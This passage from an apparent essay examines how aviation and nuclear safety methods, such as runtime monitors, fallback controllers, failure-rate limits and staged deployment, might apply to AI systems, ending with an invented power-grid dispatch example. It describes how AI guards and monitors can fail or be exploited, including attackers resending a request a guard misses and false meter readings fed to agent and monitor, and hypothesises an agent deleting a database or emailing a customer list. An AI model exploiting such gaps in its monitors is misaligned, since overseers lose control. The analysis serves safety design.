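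Safety-driver takeovers predicted later outcomes no better. In 2020 Waymo and Cruise reported similar rates, about 30,000 and 28,520 miles per disengagement respectively. Three years later Cruise lost its driverless permits, while Waymo later built a fleet of 3,000 cars.

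## What these methods offer for the deployment of AI systems

Aviation regulators don't yet have a settled way to approve a neural network whose mistakes could destroy an aircraft, even if it has a trusted backup. Anyone who wants to apply aviation's methods to AI in general is therefore borrowing from a field that is still working out how to apply them to its own AI.

### Learned components in aircraft

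The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, separates learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects to treat a frozen network much like other software, so each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority because nobody can check every version of a system that changes as it flies.

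Even a frozen network doesn't fit the usual process. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do. They can't trace a particular weight in a network this way, because the weights come from training. They also may not be able to list the ways the network could misbehave, and a safety assessment depends on that list. The FAA therefore wants companies to start with small drones and with functions whose failure would be minor. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

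The roadmap gives no credit towards approval for a monitor and backup. It treats runtime assurance as a research topic, and the FAA wants to know whether the monitor's model is right and how confident anyone can be in the backup. The FAA also asks why a backup that guarantees safe performance isn't simply the primary controller. The usual reason is that the backup flies worse than the network. But if it flies nearly as well, the FAA's question is a good one, because the operator gains little from the network.

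EASA has gone a little further. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it accepts that engineers may never fully understand a network, and suggests ways to reduce the remaining risk. One is to monitor the network's output and hand over to a traditional backup when necessary. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards turning the guidance into rules. But a monitor and backup don't reduce the evidence a manufacturer needs for the network itself by a fixed amount.

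The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for learned systems in aviation. The FAA's 2024 timetable had no completion date for it. Until regulators accept a standard like this, each manufacturer has to negotiate its own approach, and two companies with similar networks may have to produce different evidence.

### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should rely on the AI itself as little as possible. Critical systems normally require a near-complete understanding of how their critical parts behave, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead rely on guards, their name for a simple monitor and backup.

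Guarding an AI system with a backup controller works well if the guard doesn't need AI. For example, if a drone has to stay inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The quality of the drone's neural network then hardly affects the risk of it leaving that airspace.

A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard has to identify what is on the road, which usually takes a learned system. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same classifications would have had the same problem. A simpler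 guard could brake for any solid object ahead, but it would also brake for many harmless ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise based on the layered protection in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back when it strays too far, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. In a car, the first two layers could use AI, with simple emergency braking as the last. Emergency braking would then engage less often, though probably in harder cases.

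General-purpose models are harder still to assess, because the same model might write birthday poems in one product and help run a chemical plant in another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same logic, no one can say whether a language model is safe without knowing what it will be used for.

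They also examined companies' and governments' safety frameworks for AI, and found that these relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The comparison is a little harsh, because some companies also run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. But these classifiers are usually learned too, so engineers can't fully verify them.

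### Safeguarded AI changes course

The Safeguarded AI programme came closest to building such a system for general use. In the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple called for a backup policy and for ways to let the people affected decide together how much risk is acceptable. He gave the example that they might limit the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

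For a job that is already being done, the existing method is a better baseline than doing nothing. If a power grid's controller does nothing while demand rises, the power goes out. Almost any controller would look harmless by comparison, including one that caused far more blackouts than the software it replaced.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a different criticism. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and say that the approach behind Safeguarded AI explicitly covers only three: modelling the environment, specifying what counts as safe, and verifying that the system meets the specification. It leaves out searching for hazards, checking that the safety requirements address them, and making the overall safety case. They trace modern aircraft accidents, such as those of the 737 MAX, to wrong or missing requirements, and attribute none to failed verification. Better proofs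 would therefore improve verification, which aviation already does well.

But that record comes from conventional software. Nobody has a comparable record of verifying large neural networks, so Dalrymple had good reason to work on verification. Even a perfect proof would be of little use if the specification left out the danger that eventually killed someone.

Ammann (2026), who has since taken over Dalrymple's programme as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. The programme cancelled the machine-learning work that was meant to produce the controllers and their backups, and moved its £18 million to mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as grids, and has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead. By then, AI had advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers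 seemed less likely.

The revision of Dalrymple's thesis still describes a main controller, monitor and backup certified as one system, but only as a possible application. Neither version specifies how often the backup may take over. The change of course makes the programme less likely to test such a system on a real grid, but it isn't evidence that the design fails.

### Limits for the most capable models

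Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered in 2024 whether the most capable AI models should have limits like aviation's. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do without stronger safeguards. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because people care about harm. But they recommend basing most decisions on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

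AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has companies define their own risk tiers and explain which they consider acceptable. Neither sets a limit on harm per hour or on how often a safeguard may intervene.

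A capability threshold is more like aviation's severity classes than its failure limits. It is a rough measure of how much harm a model could cause, and so how much protection the model needs, but it sets no limit on how often that protection may fail. A company could put strong safeguards on a dangerous model and still have no agreed figure for how strong they must be.

### An hour of what?

Aviation limits are set per flight hour, and an hour in one airliner is much like an hour in another. An hour of AI use could be one slow conversation or thousands of automated transactions. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake once in a million tasks and completes ten tasks an hour. A new version that is ten times as fast but no more error-prone per task will make ten times as many serious mistakes per hour, which matters under an hourly limit but not under a per-task limit.

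A per-task limit is often better for work that comes in separate pieces, and an hourly limit for continuous work such as running a power grid. With either limit, averaging can hide a danger that exists only at certain moments. If an agent spends a day reading files and a second deleting a database, averaging the risk over the day makes the deletion look far safer than it is. The FAA has a rule against such averaging for dangers confined to one phase of flight, and an AI regulator could copy it by setting separate limits for the riskiest actions.

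Severity is harder to grade for AI systems. Aviation's classes depend mainly on injuries and deaths, but an AI system can also leak secrets, lose money or upset people. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare widespread distress caused by a chatbot to injuries caused by an AI-controlled chemical plant. They see this as a social and political question, so engineers can't settle it with a formula.

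Minor harms can also become intolerable on a large scale. If bad advice costs somebody £10 in one of every 10,000 conversations, few users will notice, but at 100 million conversations a day the public loses £100,000 daily. Aviation's severity classes would not account for this total, because they grade each event separately. An AI regulator would therefore need to limit total harm as well.

Human performance is a useful benchmark for some AI work, such as translation or reading X-rays. It is less useful for jobs no human does, such as checking every message in a large company for fraud. Even a good benchmark doesn't show how much better than humans a machine has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that driverless cars ten times safer than human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he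 expected that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster for the industry. An AI company could match the average human and still lose public support.

### When stopping doesn't help

A chatbot can easily enter a safe state by declining to answer. This usually does little harm, although it could matter a lot to someone asking how to treat a poisoned child. An agent in the middle of a job is more like an aircraft in flight. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, staff may be unable to use either the old system or the new one.

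Some actions also can't be undone. A backup can restore a deleted file if there is a copy, but it can't recall a customer list the agent has emailed to a stranger, so the monitor has to stop that email before it goes out. In a Simplex design, the monitor checks whether the backup could still recover after the primary's next command. For an AI agent, the monitor would similarly check whether someone could still reverse the agent's next action.

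This suggests that an agent could take reversible actions freely, with a backup that undoes the bad ones, and wait for a separate check before irreversible ones. A bank might let the agent sort invoices without supervision but hold every payment to a new account for a day. The approach fails when nobody can tell in advance which actions are reversible. Publishing a document, for example, can be undone only if nobody has copied it.

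The bank's hold on payments is a good safeguard because it only has to detect a new account number. No such rule can determine whether medical advice is sound. A second language model could check the advice, but it may have been trained on much of the same text and make the same errors. A doctor could also check it, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that people supervising automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. Independent monitors therefore transfer well to limiting what an agent can do, such as spending money or changing files, but poorly to judging whether what it says is true.

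### Identical copies and deliberate misuse

Two aircraft of the same type have the same software, but one may be landing in fog while the other cruises in clear weather. A fault that appears only in fog will rarely bring down both on the same day. But copies of an AI model can all receive the same question, or the same faulty update, within minutes, so one fault could affect many of them at once.

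Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 as a warning. The security company sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A low failure rate per computer would have offered little protection, because the computers all failed at once. Companies can reduce this danger by sending updates to a small group first, but that doesn't help with a flaw that every copy has had from the start and that only an unusual event reveals.

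Failure rates are less suited to misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Even if a guard misses only one dangerous request in a million, an attacker who finds that request can send it again, and the guard will fail every time. The failure rate measured on ordinary users then gives almost no information about the danger.

A method from the nuclear industry may transfer better to AI. Engineers define the threats that a plant must withstand, including the worst attack they consider credible. An AI company could state that its safeguards should withstand, for example, a skilled individual working for a month, but not a government. Testers could then check that claim directly. The company would have to keep revising it, because AI tools may let one person do next year what takes a team today.

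### Reporting and growing in stages

Incident reporting should transfer easily to AI. The EU's code already gives companies that sign it two days to report that their model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone has died. Noticing AI incidents is harder. Police usually turn up after a serious car crash, but a patient who follows bad advice from an AI may get worse with no sign that an AI was involved. Regulators also need a count of the hours or tasks a system has completed, or they can't tell a dangerous system from a heavily used one.

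Staged permission, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping, is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to prove a tiny failure rate in advance. A system may eventually have to run for a billion hours without a dangerous failure, but in its first year a few copies might run for only 100,000 hours between them. The regulator then needs confidence in only those hours. If engineers already have strong reasons to think the system has no dangerous faults, each hour of failure-free operation can support confidence in about ten more. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough for the first year, and the first year's record would help justify the second.

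AI products often grow much faster than that. A chatbot that goes from 1,000 testers to 100 million users increases its use 100,000-fold, which would take five tenfold stages. The company would also need strong prior reasons for confidence in the system, which a large neural network lacks. Without them, a clean record gives only about even odds of getting through the same amount of use again without a failure. Bootstrapping therefore suits a simple, well-understood guard much better than the AI that the guard protects.

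Deploying a system in stages also requires that someone can return it to an earlier stage. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Dalrymple's programme cited this kind of problem as a reason for changing course. It had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had disproved that assumption.

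### Starting with narrow tasks

A common reply to all these objections is to start with jobs where they matter least. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understand, are reasonably predictable, and have an existing controller to compare with. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative uses of general models, from the search for hazards to the final safety case.

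This makes general models less valuable, because people like using them for jobs nobody planned. But a regulator could approve a product instead of the model inside it, as the FAA does with aircraft software. A hospital might get approval to use a model for drafting discharge letters but not for choosing drug doses. Staff could still misuse it, so the software would have to block unapproved uses. The hospital might also learn little about doses from its experience with discharge letters, and each new use would require repeating much of the work.

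### An invented example: running a power grid

Suppose a regional grid operator wants an AI agent to handle dispatch, which means deciding how much electricity each power station produces. The fallback is the operator's existing software, which keeps more stations on standby and costs more to run. A monitor simulates each of the agent's instructions and rejects any that would overload a line or leave the grid unable to cope if its largest power station failed.

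The regulator limits large blackouts caused by this arrangement to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 114 years. The operator allocates half of this limit to dangers the monitor misses and half to failures of the fallback. The fallback's probability of failure on demand can then be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by the number of engagements per hour. The table assumes each engagement lasts half an hour.

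| Engagement frequency | Time share | Highest acceptable failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 5 hours | 10% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Once every 50 hours | 1% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Once every 500 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |

At one engagement every 50 hours, the fallback runs the grid about 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% in the claim about aircraft. This isn't alarming in itself, because the fallback is the software that ran the grid before, and more time under it mainly means higher costs. The handovers are more worrying, because the fallback has to take over a grid that the agent may have left in an awkward state.

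By the rule of three, the operator needs 120,000 engagements without a failure to show that the fallback meets the 1 in 40,000 limit. This would take nearly 700 years on the real grid, but a thousand simulations running at ten times normal speed could do it in six hours. The monitor also needs testing. If real dangers arise once every 100 hours and each one it misses causes a blackout, it may miss only one in 20,000. If the monitor and the simulations use the same model of the grid, a mistake in that model could make both tests look perfect.

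Storms could have the same effect here as fog did in the earlier vehicle example. Suppose 5% of engagements happen during storms, and the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 of those but just meets the limit on ordinary days. Its average probability of failure on demand is then about three times the limit. Failed engagements alone would cause 1.5 blackouts per million hours, more than the regulator allows from all causes. The operator could hand the grid to the fallback before a storm arrives, while the grid is still in good shape. This would increase the share of time the fallback is in control and probably make the grid safer.

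Suppose ten neighbouring regions buy the same agent. If their failures are independent, one of them will have a blackout about every 11 years, and its neighbours can help to restore power. If a shared fault causes all the failures, all ten will lose power together about once every 114 years. The average number of regional blackouts is the same, but no neighbour has power to spare. The regions could reduce this risk by updating their software at different times, or some could buy a different agent. These figures don't account for an attacker who feeds false meter readings to the agent and the monitor at the worst moment.

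The operator could first have the agent only suggest instructions for a year while the existing software controls the grid. If the monitor rejected one instruction every 50 hours, it would log about 175 rejections that year, enough to estimate the engagement frequency to within about 15%. The trial would show much less about the fallback, because it would never have to take over a grid that the agent had been running.
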